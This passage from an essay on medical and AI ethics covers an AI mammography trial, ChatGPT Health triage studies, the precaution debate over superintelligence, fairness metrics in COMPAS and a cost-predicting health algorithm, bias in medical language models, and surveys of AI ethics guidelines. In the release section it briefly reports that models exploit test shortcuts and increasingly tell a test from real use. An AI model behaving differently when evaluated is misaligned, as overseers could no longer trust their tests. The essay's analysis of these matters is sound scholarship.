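Finding more cancers does not always benefit the women who have them. ecancer reports that screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that only 11 fewer were found in that group in the two years afterwards. Because the researchers assigned women at random, the two groups probably had about as many cancers to begin with. Many of the extra cancers are therefore likely to be ones that standard reading would have caught at a later screening, or slow-growing ones that would never have caused trouble. Earlier treatment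 may save women with the first kind but can only harm those with the second. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, wants to follow the same women through future screening rounds, which should help to distinguish the two.

The researchers in the trial also did not collect information on race or ethnicity, so they cannot tell whether the system worked less well for some ethnic groups. This gap matters for the emergency department example.

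### How companies release a general model

Companies release general-purpose AI models on weaker evidence of benefit. They typically test a model for dangerous capabilities, train it to refuse harmful requests, and monitor its use after release. But test results before release often fail to predict how a model behaves in use, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". Models can exploit shortcuts in multiple-choice tests, and they increasingly distinguish a test from real use. Many safety-critical industries have to meet numerical standards of reliability, but nobody can yet guarantee that a general-purpose model meets such a standard.

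In July 2026 OpenAI began letting adult users in the United States connect their medical records to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) cites, as evidence of quality, scores on health scenarios written with physicians and extensive testing by physicians before release. It cites no trial of whether people who use the feature end up healthier than people who do not. American regulators had not addressed this lack of evidence. Digital Health Insights reports that the Food and Drug Administration loosened its guidance on some AI products the day before ChatGPT Health first launched in January, without directly addressing consumer chatbots.

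The first independent safety test of ChatGPT Health came out in February, after the launch. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), researchers gave the chatbot 60 medical scenarios, each in 16 versions, and it understated the urgency of more than half of the emergencies. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) reply that this figure rests on only four scenarios. The test also made the chatbot pick one of four letters and barred it from asking questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues gave the same four scenarios to six other models, which understated the urgency in 17% of responses in the original format and 50% when they answered freely. All the free answers marked as failures recommended same-day care.

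This reply shows that the headline figure is fragile, but not that ChatGPT Health is safe, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test that product. Neither team observed real patients, so neither could measure how often bad advice led to injury.

A trial like the Swedish one would be hard to run on a product that changes so quickly. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that the share of health responses with a flagged factual problem fell by 71% in two months. By the end of a two-year follow-up, the version on trial would be long out of date. But shorter randomised studies are feasible. Wu and colleagues had 101 doctors write treatment plans with and without AI, and found that a general model, GPT-5.4, improved the plans. A company could also offer a new health feature to a random half of volunteers first, then compare how many in each half got urgent care when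 they needed it.

### Precaution and the cost of waiting

Supporters of precaution hold that uncertainty about a serious harm is no excuse for failing to guard against it. The strong version requires developers to show that a technology is safe before they use or sell it. *Statement on Superintelligence*, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, applies the strong version to AI that would greatly outperform people at almost all economically relevant thinking. It calls for a ban on developing such AI until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely and keep control of it. In polling cited by *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until it had been shown to be safe and controllable.

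The case for precaution is strongest when a mistake is irreversible. A hospital can switch off software that ranks patients badly and learn from the error, but nobody could do that after losing control of a superintelligence. Waiting for conclusive evidence of danger could therefore mean waiting too long, but governments that act early may commit themselves to rules that do not work, a problem Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma".

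Critics object that strong precaution ignores the benefits people lose. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that a moratorium by one country would delay innovation and give China an enormous advantage. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that international law takes some account of cost, since the UN climate convention calls for "cost-effective" measures. But a cost-effective measure is the cheapest way to reach a given level of protection, which doesn't settle the critics' question of whether that much protection is worth what people give up for it.

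Withholding a useful system can hurt people too. In the Swedish control group, radiologists missed about 26% of cancers at screening, compared with about 20% in the AI group. If finding those cancers earlier saves lives, a hospital that refuses the system will lose patients it could have saved, and so fail people it owes care. A developer that never sells its system fails to help those patients, but most people would not say it has harmed them. A government that bans the system comes closer to harming them, because it stops them from getting help that someone is offering. So the risk to patients from waiting is a stronger objection to a ban than to a developer's own caution.

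*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) puts both sides into a mathematical model of when to release an AI system that anyone can download and run. The model subtracts a fixed amount for each year of delay, plus any harm that occurs before release. Leaving its other terms aside, if the model subtracts 3 units per year and 2 units of harm occur during a two-year delay, the delay is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 8 units of harm later. For catastrophic risks, nobody has reliable numbers to put into the model.

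Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) takes the argument against delay much further. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive today will die without a great advance in medicine. Counting only the interests of people who already exist, he concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. His analysis leaves out the future generations whom some guidelines include under beneficence.

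A critic in LessWrong's discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objects that the paper's comparison to surgery gives the patient no say and lets a planner decide when to operate. Many people care about things besides their own years of healthy life, such as their children's future. A dying patient's consent to a risky operation does not permit the surgeon to operate on everyone else in the ward.

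## Justice, from choosing research subjects to fair algorithms

Beneficence and non-maleficence concern how much good and harm people do, while justice concerns how that good and harm are distributed. A hospital can reduce the total harm to its patients and still treat some of them unfairly, as happened when the emergency department's software left patients who needed an interpreter worse off.

### Choosing research subjects

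The Belmont Report describes justice as "fairness in distribution" or what people deserve, and applies it to both individuals and classes of people. A researcher treats individuals unfairly if she offers a promising study only to patients she likes. Fairness between classes requires an order of preference in choosing subjects, such as adults before children. The report adds that an unjust pattern can arise even when every researcher treats her own subjects fairly. For example, if all the studies in a city recruit at its public clinic, poor people will bear most of the risk.

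According to *6.4.3 Justice*, a section of the online social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, people at first took the principle of justice to mean mainly that researchers must not exploit vulnerable people. But protection can go too far if it excludes people from research, because a drug that nobody has tested on women may not work well for them. In 1993 Congress required the National Institutes of Health to include women and members of minority groups in the clinical research it funds. In data science, a company can likewise exploit a group as a cheap source of data, or leave the group out of the data and sell it a product that works badly.

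### Sharing scarce care

Suppose a hospital has one free intensive care bed and two patients who need it. A retired man has a 5% chance of surviving without the bed and a 25% chance with it. A nurse, who caught the same infection at work, has a 50% chance without it and a 90% chance with it.

If the hospital goes by need, the man gets the bed, because he is in greater danger. If it goes by utility, the nurse gets it, because the bed raises her chance of survival by 40 percentage points and his by only 20. The hospital could give the patients equal chances by tossing a coin, since a bed can't be divided into equal shares. If it goes by desert, it might choose the nurse, who fell ill while caring for others, though many doctors would be uneasy about ranking patients by merit.

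The Belmont Report lists equal shares, need, effort, contribution to society and merit as accepted standards for distributing benefits and burdens, without choosing between them. The last three are all versions of desert. The list leaves out utility, but the report includes a similar rule, to maximise benefits, under beneficence.

Philosophers have tried to settle the choice with general theories of justice. Utilitarians would distribute care to do the most good. Norman Daniels, building on Rawls, argues that health care matters because illness deprives people of a fair share of opportunities, which supports giving priority to need. Libertarians hold that a distribution is just if it results from free exchange, so they would see no injustice in selling the bed. Beauchamp and Childress draw on several theories instead of adopting one. In practice, institutions such as transplant services publish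 rules for how much weight to give urgency and expected benefit.

### How AI guidelines narrowed justice

In the early AI documents that Floridi and Cowls compared, justice covered shared prosperity and social insurance as well as discrimination. Those who apply the principle often mean something narrower. *Inequity in imaging*, a 2025 statement from a subcommittee of the European Society of Radiology, warns that biased algorithms could contravene the principles of bioethics. It traces the bias to the questions researchers ask and to skewed data, such as too few images from one group, which make a tool less accurate for that group. This problem is real, and it appeals to engineers because they can measure it and often reduce it, but collecting more images would not settle broader questions of justice, such as who owns AI companies.

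Suppose a company trains a diagnostic program on scans from public hospitals, then sells it at a price that only private hospitals can afford. The program passes a test for bias because it is equally accurate for every race and both sexes. But rich patients benefit from data that poor patients supplied, much as private patients benefited from research on poor ward patients in the Belmont Report's example. A test for bias also doesn't measure how the people who label training data are treated. Some of them read descriptions of violence and abuse for low pay so that a chatbot can be trained not to repeat them.

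The right to appeal a decision has partly moved out of the principle of justice. Floridi and Cowls put accountability under explicability, although a person can understand a decision and know who made it without being able to reverse it. The EU expert group's principle of fairness, by contrast, includes the ability to contest a decision and obtain redress.

### Four measures of fairness

Even the narrower question of bias has no single answer. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) defines several measures of fairness that researchers had applied to software for flagging people as likely to commit another crime or to have a disease.

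| Measure | What must be equal across groups |
|---|---|
| Calibration | At each score, the share of people who are true cases |
| Predictive parity | Among flagged people, the share who are true cases |
| Equal false positive rates | Among people who are not true cases, the share the software flags |
| Equal false negative rates | Among true cases, the share the software misses |

Calibration and predictive parity are similar but not identical. Suppose the software flags everyone who scores 8 or more out of 10. If most flagged people in one group score 8 and most in the other score 10, a larger share of those flagged in the second group will be true cases, even though each score indicates the same risk in both groups.

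Predictive parity usually conflicts with equal error rates. The arithmetic for a group of N people shows why. The base rate, p, is the share of the group who are true cases. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of true cases that the software flags, and the positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who are true cases.

1. The software correctly flags TPR × p × N people.
2. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. The number of wrong flags is therefore [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR × p × N.
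3. The group contains (1 − p) × N people who are not true cases. Dividing the wrong flags by this number gives the false positive rate, FPR.

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

If PPV and TPR are the same in two groups but p differs, the false positive rates must differ too. In the following example, both PPV and TPR are 0.8.

| | Group A (p = 0.5) | Group B (p = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
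| True cases | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Not true cases | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A developer could reduce group A's false positive rate to 5%. To keep PPV at 0.8, TPR would then have to fall to 0.2 under the equation, so the software would miss 400 of the group's 500 true cases instead of 100. The developer could instead raise group B's false positive rate to 20% by wrongly flagging another 120 people. That would harm people in group B without helping anyone in group A, and only half of the people flagged in group B would be true cases.

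The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or if the software never flags anyone wrongly. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan reach a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They show that a calibrated score cannot have equal averages across the two groups both for true cases and for everyone else, unless the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

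The principle of justice does not determine which of these measures to use. The Belmont Report notes that the formula that equals ought to be treated equally leaves open who counts as equal. Under calibration, people are equals if they have the same score, while under equal false positive rates, they are equals if they will not reoffend. Both are reasonable ways to specify justice, an essentially contested concept whose proper meaning people endlessly dispute.

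Which errors matter most depends partly on what happens to the people who are flagged. If they are punished, false positives do the damage, so people who would not have reoffended have a strong claim to equal false positive rates. If they get extra help, the software wrongs the people it misses who needed that help. But this reasoning requires knowing what a court or hospital will do with the score, which is not a property of the software. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) similarly separates learning a fair model from making just decisions.

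### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused a widely used criminal risk score, COMPAS, of bias against Black defendants. Its journalists obtained the scores of people arrested in 2013 and 2014 in Broward County, Florida, where the court used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. They counted any score of 5 or more out of 10 as higher risk and checked who was charged with a new offence within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the full counts.

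| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged defendants who reoffended | 63% | 59% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |

Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that the score had predictive parity, meaning that a high-risk flag was about equally likely to be correct for both races. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores and colleagues also rejected the accusation, calling ProPublica's statistics faulty and reporting that the score was well calibrated by race. Each side was right about its own measure. Chouldechova showed that because the two groups reoffended at different rates, 51% and 39%, no score with predictive parity could also have had equal error rates.

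The equation also gives a rough idea of how much of the gap came from the base rates. Among white defendants, PPV was 0.59 and TPR 0.52. Using those figures with the Black defendants' base rate raises the false positive rate from 23% to 38%, most of the way to the Black defendants' rate of 45%. The gap can still cause harm. Chouldechova considers a simple policy in which flagged defendants get the maximum penalty and the others get the minimum. If the maximum were 60 days in jail and the minimum 10, then among defendants who would not reoffend, Black defendants would serve nearly 11 days more, on average, than white defendants.

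The data also had problems. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a processing error had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the predictive values but hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. More seriously, the records show charges rather than crimes. If the police were more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, the base rates were biased, and none of the four measures would reveal it.

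The dispute was about race, but a high score also indicated less risk for women than for men. Among people rated high risk, 47.5% of women reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, which Broward County did not use. Making a score mean the same for both sexes may require treating them differently, which many people would call discrimination.

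Calibration can also conceal unfairness. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) describes how a score can look calibrated because its designer has ignored information, and compares this to redlining, the practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. Suppose a bank gives everyone in a poor district a 20% risk of default, and 20% do default. The score is calibrated, but if the bank had looked at incomes, it might have found that half the applicants had a 5% risk and half had 35%. Because it ignored incomes, the lower-risk applicants are refused loans too.

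### The algorithm that predicted costs

American health systems run programmes that give extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex illnesses. Places are scarce, so many systems use software to choose whom to consider. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), using records from 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital.

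The software did not use race, yet Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score where the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

The cause was the developers' choice to predict future medical costs as a measure of need. The health systems wanted to help the patients who would benefit most, in line with the principle of utility. Benefit is hard to predict, so they assumed that the patients with the greatest need would benefit most. But care for Black patients in the United States cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably in part because Black patients had poorer access to care and less trust in doctors. A Black patient's low predicted costs could therefore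 reflect poor access to care rather than good health.

The score was well calibrated for cost, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, but it was badly calibrated for illness. Testing only whether the software predicted costs, as its developers intended, would have revealed almost nothing wrong. The developers had a reason to predict costs, since one aim of the programme was to save money. But whether to give places to the patients who cost most or to those who are sickest is a choice between standards of justice, and the developers made that choice when they decided what the software would predict.

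In a simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients above the automatic threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the threshold. The share of Black patients above the threshold rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. That often-quoted figure measures the size of the disparity rather than what a better program would achieve. The researchers also trained their own software on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the software predicted costs and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions.

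Doctors made the final enrolment decisions but corrected little of the bias. Black patients were 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. The manufacturer confirmed the result on 3.7 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. In their tests, this cut the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients with the same score by 84%.

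### Bias in newer medical AI

Designers of language models do not have to choose one outcome, such as cost, so the models' biases are harder to trace. Researchers often test for bias by changing a patient's race, sex or income while keeping the medical details the same. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) reports a test of nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for rich patients and were more likely to recommend no further tests for poor ones. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models also recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ patients as for others. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* reports a test in China that found biases related to sex, ethnicity, income and insurance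 in three Chinese models.

Changes that mostly go in one direction are stronger evidence of bias than a changed answer alone, because a model may give different answers even to an identical question. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) had five models rate the urgency of more than 9,000 real emergency visits, then swapped the patient's gender and changed the first name to match. The swap changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of the ratings, depending on the model. For the model with the most changes, the ratings moved almost equally in both directions. With DeepSeek-V3.1, however, when the two ratings differed, the woman received the less urgent one 2.15 times as often as the man.

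DeepSeek's ratings were nevertheless almost equally well calibrated for women and men, measured against who later needed hospital admission. A hospital that checked only calibration would have approved a model that regularly made women wait longer than otherwise identical men. The conflict between fairness measures seen in the COMPAS dispute therefore affects recent language models too.

Removing name, age and gender from the notes eliminated DeepSeek's bias against women. But triage nurses need to know a patient's age, and when the researchers put it back, some of the bias returned. All five models agreed less with the human ratings when asked to reason step by step. Swapping gender is also a limited test, because it is valid only if gender should make no difference. Young and Matthews left out 22 obviously sex-linked cases, but sex can matter medically in less obvious cases too, and identifying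 them requires judgment.

Other results are more reassuring. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, November 2026) tested 17 models for a bias that is well documented in human doctors. In the larger of its two studies, none of 1,386 comparisons showed a difference by race or sex that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The evidence is stronger for pain ratings than for prescriptions, because the smaller study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions.

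The advice varied far more between models than between patients. Depending on the model and its settings, the same white man received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses. Two patients with the same injury could get very different advice because their hospitals had bought different software. That also fails to treat equals equally, but an audit that compares racial groups within one model would not detect it.

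Software that reads medical images can have the same problem as language models. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, a 2026 review, describes software that was 10.7% to 11.6% worse than the subgroup average at detecting fluid around the lungs in Black patients, on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Hospitals can find such gaps only if they record patients' race, which may conflict with privacy.

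### Do the measures hide a political question?

Critics object that fairness metrics turn a political question into a technical one. Once engineers are debating which error rates to equalise, few people ask whether a court should jail anyone on the basis of a prediction. Similarly, a better label for the cost algorithm gives places to sicker patients but doesn't add any places, and a calibration chart won't show that a hospital needs twice as many nurses. People can also choose metrics to support their side of a dispute. The legal scholar Hamilton, writing in *UC Davis Law Review Online*, analyses the choice of measure in the COMPAS dispute as a strategy of argument.

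Defenders reply that the metrics expose previously hidden choices. Judges were predicting who would reoffend long before COMPAS, but nobody could list their false positives by race. COMPAS scores allowed ProPublica to count 805 Black defendants whom the software had flagged but who did not reoffend. Chouldechova's equation then showed that improving the program would not satisfy everyone. She calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one.

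The reply is partly persuasive, because people cannot argue about a trade-off they do not know exists. But it assumes that outsiders can get the data. ProPublica relied on Florida's strong open-records laws, and a hospital cooperated with Obermeyer and colleagues. Obermeyer and colleagues note that companies usually keep such algorithms private, which prevents independent researchers from finding out how a disparity arose. Without the records, a defendant or patient cannot calculate any of these rates, so whether metrics expose a choice depends partly on who owns the system and what the law requires them to disclose.

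## What surveys of AI guidelines have counted

By 2019 companies, governments and professional bodies had issued so many documents setting out ethical principles for AI that researchers began to collect them and count which principles they mentioned. Floridi and Cowls saw a close match between AI ethics and medical ethics, but they compared only six documents, so these surveys allow a better test of how far the two have converged.

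### From a web search to a list of principles

Nobody keeps a complete register of AI ethics guidelines, so researchers who survey them have to search for them. Jobin and colleagues first found 27 usable documents through four web pages that listed guidelines. They then searched Google for six phrases, such as "AI principles" and "ethical artificial intelligence", and checked the first 200 results for each, which added 28. References in these documents led to another 17. They kept looking for new guidelines until 23 April 2019 and found 12 more, for a total of 84.

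A document qualified for the survey if an organisation had issued it, its title or description referred to AI or something closely related, and it expressed a moral preference for some course of action. It also had to be in English, French, German, Greek or Italian. Laws and academic articles did not qualify.

The next step was coding, or attaching a short label to each relevant passage. For instance, a promise that customers can challenge a decision might be labeled "redress". One researcher attached 3,457 labels, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers then grouped those 1,180 into thirteen categories and merged two of the categories into others with similar meanings, leaving eleven.

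The researchers drew on the philosophical literature for their categories, so a company's promise of secure products would count towards non-maleficence even if its guidelines never used the word. They checked the categories by reflective equilibrium, the procedure that Beauchamp and Childress use to justify their four principles.

The surveys counted the documents in which each principle appeared, so a guideline that mentions privacy once adds as much to the count for privacy as one that discusses it for twenty pages.

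### What the 84 guidelines contained

| Principle | Documents | Share of the 84 | Some of the labels it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | 87% | Explainability, communication, disclosure |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | 81% | Equality, non-discrimination, inclusion, redress |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | 71% | Safety, security, harm, prevention |
| Responsibility | 60 | 71% | Accountability, liability, integrity |
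| Privacy | 47 | 56% | Personal or private information |
| Beneficence | 41 | 49% | Well-being, peace, common good |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | 40% | Consent, choice, empowerment |
| Trust | 28 | 33% | Trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | 17% | Environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | 15% | Dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | 7% | Social security, cohesion |

No principle appeared in all 84 documents, and only five appeared in more than half. Jobin and colleagues suggest that transparency may be the most common principle partly because it makes other ethical practices possible. Floridi and Cowls argue for explicability on the same grounds.

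AI guidelines mention non-maleficence more often than beneficence. One proposed reason is negativity bias, people's general tendency to give more weight to bad things than to good ones. A simpler explanation for companies is that they can promise to harm nobody much more easily than they can promise to do good.

Private companies issued 19 of the guidelines and government agencies 18. Academic and research institutions issued nine, and intergovernmental or supranational bodies eight. Non-profits issued seven, professional and scientific societies another seven, and business alliances four. The remaining twelve came from a mixture of issuers, including one from a federation of trade unions and one from a political party. In 24 cases the issuer addressed its own members, staff or similar groups.

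The published survey attributes 21 documents to the United States, 13 to the United Kingdom, 19 to the European Union and its member states, and four to Japan. It lists none from China, Africa or South America. The preprint had 20 American documents and 14 British ones because it listed the Information Accountability Foundation's big data framework as British. The counts for the principles are the same in both versions.

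### Other samples and other lists

Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, chose 21 guidelines that had proved relevant in international debate, leaving out most company policies and most documents about a single country. He checked each guideline for 22 issues. He usually counted an issue only if the guideline had at least one paragraph discussing it, but he relaxed this rule for guidelines that consisted entirely of brief mentions. Accountability, privacy and fairness were the most common issues, each counted in 17 guidelines. Transparency, safety and the common good were each counted in 15.

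Hagendorff noticed that the most common issues were ones that engineers had fixed, or could fix, by technical means. This explains the prominence of privacy and fairness better than that of accountability, since no program can make a person answer for a decision. He also connects the results with the sex of the guidelines' authors, only 37% of whom were women, citing the psychologist Carol Gilligan's finding that men typically approach moral problems through rules and justice, and women through care for others. Almost no guideline, he writes, discusses AI in the context of care, help or welfare. That omission is striking for a field that is supposed to resemble medical ethics. However, the authors' sex is weak evidence about its cause, because nine of the 21 documents do not name their authors.

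In *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Fjeld and colleagues grouped 47 principles from 36 prominent documents into eight themes. All 36 documents mentioned fairness. Privacy and accountability each appeared in 97%, transparency in 94%, safety in 81% and professional responsibility in 78%. Human control of technology and the promotion of human values each appeared in 69%.

Two other teams applied Jobin and colleagues' categories to larger samples. *AI Ethics Guidelines* (Ienca and Vayena, 2020), a report for the Council of Europe, reviewed 116 documents in seven languages, this time excluding those of intergovernmental bodies. It found growing agreement on the same five principles, but again no principle that every document shared. *Artificial intelligence ethics guidelines for developers and users* (Ryan and Stahl, 2021) analysed 91 guidelines, 82 of them from Jobin and colleagues'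 collection. It aimed to explain what each principle requires of people who build or use AI, and did not repeat the earlier survey's count. Neither study is an independent check on the eleven principles, because both teams started from them.

For *Worldwide AI ethics* (2023), Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues merged two public collections of guidelines, removed the duplicates and searched the web for more, ending up with 200 documents from 37 countries. They gave a principle its own category only if it came up more than ten times and did not fit an existing one. This produced 17 principles, including labour rights, children's rights and truthfulness, which have no heading of their own in the earlier survey. Nearly two thirds of the documents date from 2017 to 2019, before chatbots became popular. Corrêa and colleagues think the rise of AI-generated text and images has made truthfulness, one of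 the least mentioned principles, much more urgent.

Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods*, compared the main findings of ten earlier reviews and found that the principles that appeared most often closely matched the EU expert group's seven requirements.

| Survey | Sample | Method and languages | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues, 2019 | 84 guidelines | Web search, labels grouped into 11 principles; five languages | Transparency 87%, justice 81%, non-maleficence and responsibility 71% each, privacy 56% |
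| Hagendorff, 2019 | 21 guidelines (22 in a later version) | Selection by relevance, 22 issues; no stated language rule | Accountability, privacy and fairness 81% each |
| Fjeld and colleagues, 2020 | 36 prominent documents | 47 principles grouped into eight themes; documents from several continents | Fairness 100%, privacy and accountability 97% each, transparency 94% |
| Ienca and Vayena, 2020 | 116 documents | The 11 principles of 2019, with an automated word search; seven languages | The same five leading principles |
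| Ryan and Stahl, 2021 | 91 guidelines | The 11 principles of 2019, described in detail | A list of what guidelines ask of developers and users |
| Corrêa and colleagues, 2023 | 200 documents | Two collections and a web search, 17 principles; five languages | Transparency, reliability and safety, fairness, privacy and accountability lead |
| Papademas and colleagues, 2025 | Ten earlier reviews | Comparison of their main principles | A close match with the EU's seven requirements |

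Readers may also see 77% quoted for Hagendorff's three leading issues, as in Corrêa and colleagues' summary of his work. That figure is consistent with 17 of the 22 guidelines in the later version.

### Documents that copy one another

A survey counts each document separately, but many guidelines borrow from others. The 84 documents in Jobin and colleagues' sample include AI4People's framework, the six documents it summarised, and the EU expert group's guidelines, which started from AI4People's five principles. A demand in the Asilomar AI Principles, one of the six, could therefore be counted three times: there, in AI4People's framework and in the EU guidelines.

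Some organisations also appear more than once. Five of Hagendorff's 21 guidelines are two versions of *Ethically Aligned Design* and three reports by the AI Now Institute, an American research centre. He excluded a book on the grounds that it only repeated the Asilomar principles, but it would be hard for any survey to identify every document that borrows from another.

The counts are a fair guide to how widely a principle has spread, even when guidelines borrow from one another, because a government that copies a principle has still chosen to endorse it. They are much weaker evidence that many groups reached the same conclusion independently.

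The surveys also draw on one another. According to Papademas and colleagues, a 2024 review of research on AI auditing grouped the terms it found into eight principles, then added sustainability, dignity and solidarity for completeness, although none of the studies it covered explicitly mentioned them. The result was the same eleven principles that Jobin and colleagues listed in 2019. Papademas and colleagues' own comparison has a similar weakness. The EU guidelines are in both Jobin and colleagues' sample and Hagendorff's, so it is not surprising that combining such surveys gives a list like the EU's.

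### English searches

Jobin and colleagues accepted documents in five languages, but their six search phrases were all in English. They would probably have missed a guideline written only in Greek unless another document or web page mentioned it.

A larger sample did not solve this problem. Corrêa and colleagues could read English, French, German, Portuguese and Spanish. They found 58 documents from the United States, 11 from China and one from Africa, though China publishes more research papers on AI than the United States. They warn against concluding that people in places with few documents ignore the subject. Seventeen of the African Union's 55 member states have laws on data protection and privacy, for example, but these do not appear in a search for AI guidelines. The share of documents that mention a principle therefore does not measure its support worldwide, and a survey of more languages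 might well rank the principles differently.

### Mentions and commitments

Hagendorff's table gives one mark for fairness to both Microsoft's principles, which are 75 words long in the version Hagendorff used, and the first edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, which has more than 108,000 words. The marks do not distinguish between a detailed argument, an instruction to employees and a single word on a web page. The longer document is not necessarily the stronger commitment, since IEEE cannot make any company follow it, while Microsoft can at least instruct its own staff.

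The automated part of Ienca and Vayena's analysis used an even looser test. The software counted a theme as present if any of the theme's search terms appeared even once in the text. The researchers had built these terms from the labels of the 2019 survey, which include ordinary words such as "access", "choice" and "benefits", so a page that offered customers a choice of products could count towards autonomy. The researchers also read and coded documents by hand, which reduces this risk, but a word search is still likely to overstate how many guidelines seriously address a principle.

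The wording can also differ greatly in strength. Ryan and Stahl found guidelines that said what developers "must do" and others that recommended the same things "if possible". Even opposite advice can fall into the same category. Most of the 28 documents that mention trust call for people to trust AI or for AI to be trustworthy, but Jobin and colleagues found one that warned against trusting it too much.

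The totals don't show which principle should give way when two conflict. A company that promises both privacy and transparency adds one to each count, even if it hasn't considered what to do when explaining one customer's score would reveal another customer's data. Beauchamp and Childress's method is largely about such conflicts, so every document in a survey could include all four of their principles without any document applying the method.

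### How much depends on the categories

The choice of categories can change the result of a survey of the same documents. Hagendorff lists transparency and explainability as separate issues, found in 15 and 10 guidelines respectively. At least 17 of the 21 guidelines discuss one or both, so if the two were combined under transparency, it would rank first or tie for first.

Solidarity ranks last in the 2019 survey, appearing in 7% of the documents. It appears in nearly half of the documents in Hagendorff's table because he combined it with social inclusion, which the 2019 survey had put under justice.

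Counts for sustainability vary even more. Another version of Corrêa and colleagues' survey, *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2024), reports that only 4% of Hagendorff's documents mention it. That figure probably comes from his category for hidden costs, which covers energy and poorly paid labelling work and is marked for only one document. His category for the common good, sustainability and well-being is marked for 15 documents, or 71%. Neither figure is strong evidence of how much people in AI ethics care about the environment.

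### Has AI ethics converged on medical ethics?

By Jobin and colleagues' count, AI guidelines only partly reflect the four principles of biomedical ethics. Justice and non-maleficence each appear in more than half of the documents, while beneficence falls two documents short of a majority. Respect for autonomy appears in only 40%, despite its prominence in modern medicine. The most common principle in the guidelines is transparency, which is not one of the four.

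That result depends heavily on how transparency and privacy are classified. Gorelik and colleagues, in their review of AI in healthcare, put transparency under respect for autonomy because patients need information to make their own decisions. Privacy could also go there, if it means a person's control over what others know about her. If we move both and change nothing else, any document that mentions autonomy, transparency or privacy counts towards autonomy.

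| Principle | Original count | Count after regrouping |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | Counted under autonomy |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | 68 |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | 60 |
| Responsibility | 60 | 60 |
| Privacy | 47 | Counted under autonomy |
| Beneficence | 41 | 41 |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | Between 73 and 84 |

The new count for autonomy must be at least 73, because 73 documents mention transparency. It could be as high as 84 if the remaining 11 all mention autonomy or privacy, but this can't be determined from the totals alone. Either way, autonomy rises from seventh place to first, although the guidelines themselves are unchanged. Three of the four biomedical principles now appear in more than half of the documents, and two of them, autonomy and justice, rank first and second.

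This regrouping is biased in favor of medical ethics. A company that shows its source code to an auditor is being transparent, but it isn't helping a customer make a choice. Many of the 73 documents discuss transparency as a way to reduce harm, improve systems or meet legal requirements, so a careful coder would put only some of the passages on transparency under autonomy. The original grouping has the opposite bias, because it separates information from the choices that people need it for.

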